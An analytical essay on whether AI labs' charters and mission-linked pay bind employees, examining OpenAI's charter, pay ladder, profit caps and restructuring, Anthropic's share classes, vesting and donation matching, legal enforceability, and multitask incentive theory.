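# Can a charter bind its employees' incentives? Pay tied to mission adherence in AI labs and other mission-driven firms

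## What charters, mission-linked pay and "binding" mean

OpenAI published a charter in 2018, a short statement of its purpose and the principles it means to follow. In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to the charter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) repeated this the same week.

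Can a charter change what employees gain by choosing one action over another? The question arises in many kinds of organisation that write down a purpose and then try to make pay depend on it. Mission-linked pay means any pay, promotion or company shares that depend on serving that purpose. Judging whether it works requires some terms from company law and pay practice, and a definition of "binding".

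### Charters and companies

OpenAI's charter states the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Two of the charter's commitments bear on pay. OpenAI promises to keep conflicts of interest among its staff and other stakeholders to a minimum where they could get in the way of benefiting everyone. It also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. An employee who owns part of OpenAI would probably lose money if the company kept the second promise, which is the kind of conflict the first promise is about.

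Lawyers use "charter" differently, to mean the certificate of incorporation (some organisations call it the articles), the filing that creates a company and fixes its legal purpose. The difference matters in disputes. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, based its case on the articles of incorporation because the legally enforceable duty to put the public ahead of investors came from OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit.

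A company can rewrite a published statement of principles whenever it likes. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set out five principles under new headings such as "Democratization" and "Adaptability", and promised only that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its operating principles change. OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission. US nonprofits describe their mission in an annual tax filing, and the programmer Simon Willison collected OpenAI's versions from 2016 to 2024 to show every edit. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" in the 2024 version, Fortune (2026) reported.

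OpenAI's for-profit arm is now a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines this as a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the ownership at the time of the change, in October 2025, as 26% for the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for investors and current and former employees. Staff are therefore part-owners of a company whose directors may, and sometimes should, put other interests ahead of the owners' returns.

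### Salary, level, bonus and equity

An advertisement for OpenAI's *Senior Manager, People Compliance* (2026) lists the usual parts of a technology worker's pay: a salary of $228,000 to $285,000, equity, and a performance-related bonus for those eligible. A firm normally sets the salary range by level, which is an employee's rung on its job ladder. Level commonly determines the size of equity grants too, so a promotion can be worth much more than the increase in salary.

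Equity means shares, or rights whose value follows that of the company. An equity grant vests, meaning that the employee comes to own it in instalments over some years or when some condition is met. Startups have long added a one-year "cliff", under which an employee who leaves within the first twelve months gets nothing and the first quarter of the grant vests on the anniversary. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) reports that OpenAI dropped the cliff to compete with other AI labs for scarce staff. A firm under that kind of pressure has reason to loosen any condition that makes its shares less attractive, including one tied to its mission.

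Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees turn them into cash mostly through tender offers, which are arranged sales to investors at an agreed price. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI's staff sold some of their stakes this way in February 2024, at a valuation of $86 billion.

Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, put the company's workforce at about 4,000. Suppose an employee holds $1.5 million of shares, and the company delays a product for safety reasons and loses a tenth of its valuation. The employee loses $150,000 on paper, more than half a year's salary at any point in the advertised range. A somewhat better performance review for having supported the delay may not count for much against that loss.

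### Three senses of "bind"

In the narrowest sense, the legal one, a promise is binding if a particular person can go to court, or a regulator can act, to make the promiser keep it. Public benefit corporations show why it matters who can enforce the promise. Under the Delaware Code, their directors owe no duty to the people whom the public benefit is supposed to help. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing requirement, although in a company listed on an exchange $2 million worth is enough if that is less. For a private company valued at $852 billion, as OpenAI was by May 2026, 2% is about $17 billion. A director's decision also meets the requirement if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

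A claim that a company betrayed its mission can also fail because it was filed too late. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders had betrayed the founding nonprofit mission, and sought more than $100 billion for the nonprofit arm. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a jury unanimously found that Musk had waited too long, and the judge dismissed the claims. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its mission. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* adds that Musk planned to appeal.

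A commercial contract can also conflict with a published promise. An account reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #16* concerns the charter's promise to assist a rival project. While OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's investment, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of the rival lab Anthropic, put preserving that promise at the top of a list of safety demands. As the deal was closing, he found that it gave Microsoft the power to block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By the same account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Microsoft could presumably have enforced its power in court, but it is hard to see who outside OpenAI could have enforced the charter's promise.

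A promise can bind in a second sense, without any court, if ignoring it costs money. A manager can withhold a bonus without a lawsuit, and most mission-linked pay is meant to work this way. But keeping the promise may reduce the employee's other pay, as in the example of the delayed product, so the incentive depends on the combined effect of both kinds of pay.

In the third sense, a charter binds people when they keep to it because they believe they ought to. Hao's portrait of OpenAI in 2020 suggests some of this, with Greg Brockman, then the chief technology officer, reciting the charter "like scripture". This sense of obligation doesn't require grading or legal enforcement, and it can cover situations that nobody foresaw when drafting a contract. But it is also easy to claim, so it is the hardest of the three for an outsider to verify.

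### The main designs

The practice Hao reported is graded adherence, in which a manager judges how well an employee lives up to the charter, and that judgement affects the employee's level or pay. If two engineers have equal output but one reported a flaw that delayed a launch, the manager can promote that engineer first. The decision depends on the manager's judgement, and the manager may have wanted the launch.

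A metric-linked bonus depends on a number instead of someone's judgement. A drilling company might tie a fifth of each manager's bonus to the injury rate, for example. It is harder for personal preference to influence the number, but the number covers only what the firm can count. Paying for that part of a job can draw effort away from the rest, which economists call the multitasking problem.

Equity contracts can put the mission first. When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, it required all investors and employees to sign that the company's obligation to the charter came before their financial stakes, even if they lost everything. It also capped their returns (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, employees had caps negotiated in advance, and anything above the caps went to the nonprofit. These terms did not reward anyone for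 serving the mission, but they took away stakeholders' grounds for complaint when the company sacrificed profit. The caps also removed the gain from success beyond a certain point, though below the cap an employee still earned more when the company was worth more. OpenAI said at the time that it might update the arrangement, and since October 2025 all its shareholders have held the same ordinary stock.

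OpenAI's founders had considered separating staff wealth from the work altogether. In a 2015 email in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed giving researchers a competitive salary and a large financial upside "uncorrelated to what they build", in the form of equity in Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran. He wanted researchers to have no financial reason to favour one use of the technology over another. Musk objected that November, in another message in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, that Y Combinator stock on top of a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He seems to have worried that people paid in another organisation's stock would not be motivated to help OpenAI succeed.

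A clawback lets a firm recover pay it has already given an employee. For example, a bank might pay a bonus in March, learn in October that the sales behind it were fake, and take the money back. Clawbacks suit provable misconduct or failure, but they do little about an employee who breaks no rule and merely gives the mission a low priority.

Donating equity changes where the money goes but leaves the grant the same. An engineer might pledge half their shares to charity, perhaps with the employer matching the gift. Using the earlier figures, the delayed product would then cost the engineer $75,000 personally instead of $150,000. But the charity would lose the other half, so an engineer who cares a great deal about the charity has nearly as much reason as before to want a higher share price.

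### Bind, select or signal

Any of these designs binds if it leads people to act differently from how they otherwise would, at some sacrifice to themselves or to the firm. Requiring a sacrifice excludes easy, unimportant changes, such as staff quoting the charter in their self-assessments once pay depends on it.

Pay tied to a charter can sway a narrow range of employees. Let *c* be what an employee loses by doing what the charter requires, *m* what doing it is worth to the employee for its own sake, *r* the firm's reward for doing it, and *q* the chance that the firm notices and pays. The employee acts if *m* + *qr* is greater than *c*, so the reward binds only people for whom *m* is less than *c* but *m* + *qr* is greater. If the employee who stands to lose $150,000 has a 50% chance of a raise worth $40,000, *qr* is $20,000, and the raise sways only those who already value the right action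 at between $130,000 and $150,000. People who value it more would do it anyway, and people who value it less would still refuse. Most choices at work involve much smaller losses, and a modest reward has more effect on them. The calculation also assumes that the reward doesn't change *m*, but it may weaken a person's own motive, an effect known as crowding out.

A mechanism selects if it changes who joins or who stays. A firm whose contracts rank the mission above the value of its shares may attract applicants who like that ranking and put off those who don't. Its staff will then behave better than a rival's, even though the contract hasn't changed anyone's conduct. This can be just as good for the firm as changing conduct, but the same contract would do little for a workforce already in place, and the effect could fade once high pay attracts people who would have signed any contract.

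A mechanism is a signal if it only communicates the firm's values to staff or outsiders. Signals can be useful, and one may later become something stronger, for instance when an applicant takes it seriously and joins. But a firm can send a signal without changing its behavior.

Arrangements other than pay can also pass the test of binding. Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, which the nonprofit foundation runs. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), evidence in the Musk trial showed that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. If those models would otherwise have gone out on schedule, the committee bound the company by having them delayed, and it did so through its authority rather than anyone's bonus. The campaigners say they do not know when or why this happened.

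### What each kind of evidence can show

Contracts, statutes and charters establish what staff stand to gain or lose on paper. They can rule out some mechanisms, since a clause that costs nobody any money cannot bind financially, but they don't show whether anyone has ever acted on the others. Economic theory predicts where a reward should fail or backfire, given assumptions about what people want.

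Experiments with hired workers test those assumptions. Researchers randomly assign workers to different pay schemes or missions, so any difference in behaviour between the groups must come from the scheme or mission. This is about the cleanest evidence of binding available. If researchers also let workers choose their job, they can measure selection separately. But the work lasts only hours or days, the sums are small, and nobody's career is at stake. Trials inside working organisations run longer and use real staff, but few employers will randomise pay, and those that agree may be unusual.

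Company data cover the real salaries of many employees, but they make it hard to distinguish binding from selection. A firm that cares about safety may both adopt a safety bonus and hire careful people, so its low injury rate would be weak evidence that the bonus works. Surveys can measure whether employees feel obliged, which payroll records cannot, but they depend on what employees are willing to tell a researcher or an employer.

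Case histories show what happened to a pay scheme once large sums depended on it, often through internal documents that investigators or courts forced companies to disclose. Most investigations follow a disaster, so the record leans towards failures, and no one can observe how the same company would have behaved without the bonus. The episodes at AI labs are the most relevant to the question, but they are also the fewest, and many of the people who describe them hold or gave up shares in the companies.

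## What AI labs' charters and pay contracts say

OpenAI's one-page 2018 charter has four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. Most of the commitments under them give the company wide discretion. For example, OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to providing public goods. In 2018 those goods included most of its research, though OpenAI already expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. The charter also says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, such as a trustee's duty to a beneficiary. A beneficiary can usually sue a trustee who neglects that duty, but humanity can't sue OpenAI.

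OpenAI makes a more definite promise to stop competing with a rival that shares its values and start assisting it. It gives a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. But it leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so OpenAI would judge whether the rival's values match, how likely the rival is to succeed and what assistance means. Under the next heading, OpenAI says it must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. An engineer who wants to go faster and one who wants to slow down can therefore both quote the charter in support.

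### The charter in the pay ladder

OpenAI's managers had to grade employees against the charter. Hao described a ladder of numbered levels, with OpenAI's expectations of staff at each one. Some columns covered areas such as engineering expertise and research direction, and the last covered culture, including the charter. At level 3, employees had to understand and internalise the charter. At level 5, they had to make sure their own and their teammates' projects were consistent with it. At level 7, they were responsible for upholding and improving it and for holding others in the organisation to it.

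Internalising a charter requires no sacrifice from an employee, and a manager can hardly tell whether someone who recites it fluently believes it or wants a raise. Keeping projects consistent with it could require some sacrifice, for instance if an engineer has to drop a project that customers want, but the text permits so much that few projects would clearly violate it. Holding others to it could hurt an employee far more, because at level 7 the others probably include the executives who decide the employee's pay. So the ladder seems to have required real sacrifice from only a few senior people. How much a poor mark for culture hurt anyone would depend on how managers weighed it against engineering and research, and Hao gave no figure for that.

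Paying for adherence through levels has another drawback. Higher levels usually come with larger equity grants, so the employees OpenAI rewarded most for upholding the charter would also tend to own the most equity, and would lose the most if the company stopped competing and helped a rival.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still grades staff this way. Fortune found in early 2026 that OpenAI's job listings stressed mission alignment, along with ability and technical depth, but this concerns hiring rather than pay.

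### Ranking the mission above returns

The agreements that investors and employees signed in 2019 addressed the conflict between the charter and staff equity more directly than the ladder did, by ranking the charter above the value of anyone's stake. The operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company also stated that the duty to the mission and to the charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

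The agreements did not change what employees wanted, though. If the board had used these powers to halt a profitable product, employees would still have lost money, so they would have had reason to argue against the halt beforehand or leave for another lab afterwards.

The profit cap could change an employee's incentives, but only if their stake was close to the cap. Suppose an employee's cap is $10 million, their stake is worth $8 million, and the company is considering a gamble with an even chance of doubling its value or destroying it. Without a cap, the gamble would be worth half of $16 million, or $8 million, the same as refusing it. With the cap, it is worth half of $10 million, or $5 million, so the employee does better if the company refuses. This is a safety benefit, because many people fear that companies racing to build AGI will take reckless gambles for a huge payoff. But if the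 employee's stake is worth $1 million, doubling it would still leave it far below the cap, so the cap has no effect on this choice.

Most staff were probably in the second position for most of the time the cap was in place. They held profit participation units, which are claims on the company's future profits. Sacra's *Fundraising Fuels OpenAI Employee Upside* emphasises that these units rose in value whenever new investors bought in at a higher price. An employee could gain from each funding round, and sell units in a tender offer, long before OpenAI made enough profit for anyone to reach their cap.

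### What OpenAI kept and dropped

By May 2025, OpenAI was defending a plan to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) presented the change as part of "nearly a decade of OpenAI's continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission". It promised that the nonprofit would control the new corporation and be a large shareholder in it.

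OpenAI completed the conversion that October. Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the plan, compared the old structure with the new one and found that several protections survived. OpenAI kept its charter, including the commitment to stop competing and assist, and it kept a board with a majority of independent members. The attorneys general still oversee the nonprofit's control functions and OpenAI's compliance with 20 requirements they set. But the nonprofit lost the right to govern AGI once OpenAI develops it, according to the same comparison.

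For employees, the larger change was in how the mission ranks against profit. *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, published by Tech Policy Press before the conversion, contrasted the old duty to put the mission ahead of profit with the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who only have to consider the public benefit. It urged OpenAI to write the mission's absolute priority into the new company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI did so only in part. Under its agreements with the attorneys general, directors must consider the mission alone when they decide safety and security questions, but otherwise they balance it against shareholders' returns. Not For Private Gain describes these safety decisions, such as how quickly to resume training a model after a dangerous incident, as the narrow domain in which the nonprofit kept total control.

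An employee's equity still carries some risk that directors will put safety first, but without the 2019 caps the employee gains from every increase in the company's value. On pay, I would count this as a clear loss for the mission, although much of the extra value still goes to a charitable owner because the nonprofit holds about a quarter of the company.

OpenAI then dropped two commitments from its mission statement, one to safety and one to being "unconstrained" by a need to make money for investors, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. The five principles that Altman published in April 2026 mention AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the charter, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* (2026). Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) adds that the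 principles omit the promise to stop competing.

The 2018 charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and the conversion left it in place, so both articles seem to go too far in treating the principles as a replacement for it. The promise appears in the charter but not in the newer principles. If managers still grade adherence, an employee who wants a good review would probably do better to follow the principles.

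### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and built its mission into its legal form and voting rights. The details became public when the company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US companies file before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's for-profit arm now is, but it is unusual in having five share classes, which separate voting power from financial stakes.

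| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
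| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

The trust is the part of Anthropic's structure that most resembles OpenAI's old rule about directors without a stake. Anthropic describes its trustees as "financially disinterested". They elect four of the seven directors, and the founders' share decides the other three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board, and one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. Each trustee serves a one-year term that the trust can renew without limit. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives a fixed annual fee, Financial Express reports, so a higher share price doesn't increase his pay.

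The separation between money and mission does not extend to the directors whom the trustees elect. From the 2027 annual meeting, Anthropic will pay each outside director $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, so about three-quarters of a director's basic pay will depend on the share price. This is normal at a listed company, and $325,000 may matter little to someone already wealthy, but the directors vote on whether to delay a model.

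The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to elect directors willing to do so. The current trustees have backgrounds in global health, national security, central banking and physics, going by the list in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

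Lichtenberg calculates that the seven founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep the controlling vote. If a majority of them can't agree, their controlling share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. Their control ends if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, and Anthropic takes the share back without payment 450 days later, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The founders can therefore accept a commercial loss for the mission without fear that investors will vote them out. They have the same protection if they neglect the mission, and then only the trust's directors could stop them.

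Class E shares give ordinary staff a vote but no financial stake, so an employee who votes one to protect the mission loses nothing on that share. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, staff could either stop the founders from overruling the trustees or help them do it. But these employees also own Class A stock or options, and someone with $5 million of Class A stock may well consider that when casting a vote that could lower its price.

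### What makes Anthropic's equity vest

Most of the money is in those ordinary shares and options, so their conditions are probably the best place to look for mission-linked pay. Anthropic pays staff largely in restricted stock units, each of which is a promise to deliver one share once certain conditions are met. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* describes two conditions. Employees have to stay, for four years in most cases, and the units also have a "performance-based" condition. That second condition is met when the registration statement for the company's stock-market listing takes effect, so it isn't tied to the mission.

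The executives' terms are similar. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received $17.96 million in 2025, including $9.26 million in stock units and $4.03 million in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The stock units vest quarterly from February 2026, and vesting also required the listing. The options vested monthly during 2025. The board promised Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, more stock units in 2026. Some of these depend on their staying and some on the listing, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026).

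The contract of Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, also lets his unvested options vest early in certain circumstances if the company's ownership changes. Anthropic valued that right at about $134 million at the end of 2025.

None of the reported conditions concerns safety, the mission or Anthropic's compliance with its own safety policies. As far as anyone has reported, the reward for doing what the mission requires, *r* in the earlier calculation, is therefore zero in these contracts. Anthropic may well consider the mission when it decides whom to promote or how large a grant to give, and a securities filing would not normally show that. But any such grant would still pay out in the same way as everyone else's.

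IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that, as of June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth about $98 billion more than their holders would have to pay for the shares. Anthropic had 5,300 employees by the end of September, up from about 940 at the end of 2024. If current staff held all the options equally, which they certainly don't, each would have about $18.5 million. A safety decision that lowered the share price by a tenth would cost the option holders roughly $10 billion together.

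Anthropic warns investors that pursuing its public benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. It also warns that its structure could produce decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to the filing as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. These warnings help protect the company against disappointed shareholders, much as OpenAI's 2019 agreements did. Such decisions could also reduce the pay of employees who hold options.

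### Giving the shares away

Anthropic responds to its staff's wealth mainly by encouraging them to give it away. All seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, Fortune reported in January 2026. A pledge is normally only a statement of intent until the donor transfers the money or signs something a charity could enforce, so the founders can presumably still change their minds.

Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity whose donor recommends the grants. Those shares are a little under 2% of the 245 million that the filing lists under his name. Financial Express reports that he keeps the votes on them through irrevocable proxies.

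Keeping the pledge would reduce a founder's financial interest in the share price but still leave him with a large one. After the listing, Amodei had about 237 million shares of his own, counting options and stock units. If he gives away 80% of them, he keeps about 47 million, worth $4.2 billion at the 20 November closing price of $88.91. A 10% fall would then cost him about $420 million. That may not matter much to someone who would still have billions, and a founder who also controls the company has other reasons to act as he does.

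Employees have a more generous arrangement, in which Anthropic matches the equity they donate. About half take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. In 2022 Anthropic's job board listed a 3-to-1 match on up to half of an employee's grant. For people who joined from 2025, the match is reportedly 1-to-1 on up to a quarter of the grant, while earlier staff kept their terms.

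An early employee with $2 million of stock who pledges half of it would send $4 million of stock to their chosen cause, because the 3-to-1 match adds $3 million to the $1 million pledge. If the shares then fell by 10%, the cause would lose $400,000 and the employee would lose $100,000 on the stock they kept. If they had pledged nothing, the fall would have cost them $200,000 and the cause nothing.

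Suppose that the employee values a dollar for the cause as much as *w* dollars of their own. The fall costs them the equivalent of $100,000 + $400,000*w* if they pledged and $200,000 if they didn't, so the pledge gives them a larger stake in the share price whenever *w* is more than a quarter. But someone with a *w* below a quarter would have little reason to pledge, because they would be giving up a dollar to produce four dollars for the cause that they value at less than one of their own. With the 1-to-1 match, both thresholds are a half. Leaving aside tax deductions and the wish to look generous, the pledge therefore makes everyone for whom it is worthwhile care more about the valuation.

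The match may still be a good idea. A generous employee may think that a dangerous product would do far more harm than $400,000 of grants could repair, and the match may attract generous people to the company. But until the charity sells the stock and puts the money elsewhere, the match does not weaken the link between what staff want and what the company is worth, and it strengthens that link for the most generous staff.

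The company's own gift also becomes worth more as the company's value rises. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, 846.8 million of them, to a new Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. At a baseline of $1 trillion, the fund's 5% would be worth $50 billion. If Anthropic's value then rose to $1.5 trillion and the board added the 2%, the fund's 7% would be worth $105 billion, ignoring any dilution from new shares. The fund would more than double in value while the company grew by half.

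The extra shares are discretionary, and Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reported in October that Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline, the fund's governance or any ceiling on its stake. Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, counting the founders' pledges and the employee match. This puts a lot of money toward good causes and shares the gains from AI widely, but it gives nobody a reason to accept a lower valuation for the sake of safety.

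### A Mars colony and a European code

A company can tie an equity award to its mission. According to Mint, SpaceX has promised Elon Musk restricted shares with extra votes if its market value grows to $7.5 trillion and it puts one million people on Mars. A Mars colony is SpaceX's stated ambition, and anyone could check whether it exists. Anthropic and OpenAI would have trouble writing a similar condition, because nobody can measure how much AGI has benefited humanity, and a lab's safety record often becomes clear only after something has gone wrong.

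The Mars award would also pay Musk nothing for a decision that brought the colony closer but kept SpaceX's value below $7.5 trillion, because he has to meet both conditions. Both goals are so remote that the award probably has little influence on any particular decision this year. An AI lab could improve on this design by letting the mission condition alone cancel an award. For example, an executive's stock units might not vest in any year when outside evaluators found that the company had released a model in breach of its safety policy. The reported terms at OpenAI and Anthropic include no such condition.

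European regulators have come closest to asking AI labs to tie pay to mission adherence. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter includes a measure on "healthy risk culture" among the people responsible for managing the most serious risks. One sign of such a culture is that staff who assess and reduce these risks have incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking. Other signs are anonymous staff surveys and internal reporting channels that people actually use.

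The clause is weaker than a rule on pay, such as the rules banking regulators have on bonuses. A signatory to the code could point to its surveys and reporting channels and leave its stock plan unchanged. The clause also mainly concerns staff who handle risk, rather than the much larger number who build and sell products. But it does give a regulator a reason to ask how a lab pays its safety staff.

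### Who could enforce these promises

Employees would probably struggle to enforce OpenAI's charter as a contract. American courts sometimes treat a company's written policies as a contract with its staff, but they look for specific promises. In *Pine River State Bank v. Mettille* (1983), Minnesota's supreme court enforced the disciplinary steps in a bank's employee handbook but held that an employer's general statements of policy are not offers that a worker can accept. Most of OpenAI's charter looks like general policy. Even the promise to assist a rival depends on OpenAI's judgement and on agreements that OpenAI has yet to write, so a court would have trouble deciding when the company had broken it. The 2019 agreements were contracts, but in them employees accepted that the charter came first, which gave OpenAI a defence and gave employees no obvious way to demand that OpenAI follow the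 charter.

Twelve former OpenAI employees tried to help enforce the mission from outside by filing a brief in support of Musk's case against the conversion. They argued that the nonprofit structure had been central to recruiting people like them. One of them, Todor Markov, went further in a declaration, calling the charter a "smokescreen" that attracted idealistic staff without constraining the company. His declaration was one side's evidence in a lawsuit, and he had lost trust in the leadership. If he is right, the charter influenced who joined OpenAI, even though it bound nobody afterwards.

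Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether a charter is enforceable. His claims rested on what OpenAI's founders had told him as a donor, so even a win would have done little to clarify employees' rights. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the for-profit conversion before trial and treated Musk's chances on the charitable trust claim as about even. The jury later found that he had sued too late, so the merits of that claim were never decided.

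Attorneys general are in a stronger position, because they do not need to own shares or to have given money. The San Francisco Foundation published a petition describing the California attorney general's power to supervise charitable assets, investigate transactions and enforce the purpose to which a charity has dedicated its property. The 20 requirements on OpenAI's conversion came from this kind of authority, which applies to OpenAI because it began as a charity. Anthropic began as a company, so the people who can sue over how it balances mission and profit are its stockholders.

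Anthropic's listing has made it much easier for stockholders to sue. While the company was private, they needed to hold 2% of the shares between them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, estimates about 16.9 billion shares on a fully diluted count, which includes options and other claims that could become shares. On that count, 2% is about 340 million shares, more than any co-founder holds. Now that Anthropic is listed, $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83.

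Many long-serving employees presumably own that much. In principle, any of them could ask a Delaware court to rule that the board had neglected the public benefit, although the test is lenient towards directors and any damages would normally go to the company. If the employee won, the value of their own shares would quite possibly fall. An investor with $2 million of stock could sue on the grounds that the board had given the mission too much weight, in the hope of raising the value of their shares.

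## Why adherence to a mission is hard to pay for

In his 1975 essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr described organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but promote professors mostly for research. An AI lab does something similar if it promotes engineers for shipping products and hopes they will also uphold the charter. A lab can reward both, as OpenAI's ladder tried to do, but this works only if the reward for the mission is large enough compared with the other rewards, and if someone can judge fairly who has earned it.

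### Two tasks, one employee

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave economists their standard model of this problem, in which an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure some much better than others. Paying for the measurable tasks makes the worker try harder, but it also draws the worker's attention away from the other tasks. The paper's main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, because the tests don't cover them. The paper also mentions a teacher in South Carolina who gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating.

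Companies have had the same trouble. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on the repairs customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into paying for work they didn't need. Sears dropped the scheme in 1992, while California officials were preparing to close its repair business across the state (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993, *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*).

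For example, suppose an employee divides effort between output, e₁, and mission care, e₂, such as checking a model for dangerous behaviour. The employee gets 1 unit of satisfaction from each unit of effort on either task, and the firm can add bonuses of b₁ and b₂ per unit. Effort is also tiring, which reduces the employee's satisfaction by ½e₁² + ½e₂² + ½e₁e₂. The squared terms make each extra hour on a task harder than the last, and the final term makes an hour on one task more tiring the more the employee has worked on the other.

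The employee raises each kind of effort until the burden of one more unit equals its benefit. That means 1 + b₁ = e₁ + ½e₂ for output and 1 + b₂ = e₂ + ½e₁ for mission care. Solving these equations gives mission care of 0.67 + 1.33b₂ − 0.67b₁, or zero if that number is negative.

| Output bonus b₁ | Mission bonus b₂ | Output effort e₁ | Mission care e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
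| 1 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.67 | 0.67 |

With no bonuses, the employee puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. An output bonus of 1 triples output effort and reduces mission care to zero, although the employee enjoys mission care as much as before. To bring mission care back to 0.67, the firm has to add a mission bonus of 0.5.

The mission bonus has to rise by half as much as the output bonus. When the output bonus is 10, the employee puts no effort into mission care until the mission bonus passes 4.5. A mission grade that would matter a great deal at a charity could therefore have no effect at a firm where output brings large gains in equity. The one-half comes from the final term in the cost. If the two tasks competed less for the employee's energy, the mission bonus could be smaller, but it would still have to rise with the output bonus. An output bonus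 would increase mission care only if the tasks helped each other, for instance because careful testing made the next model easier to build.

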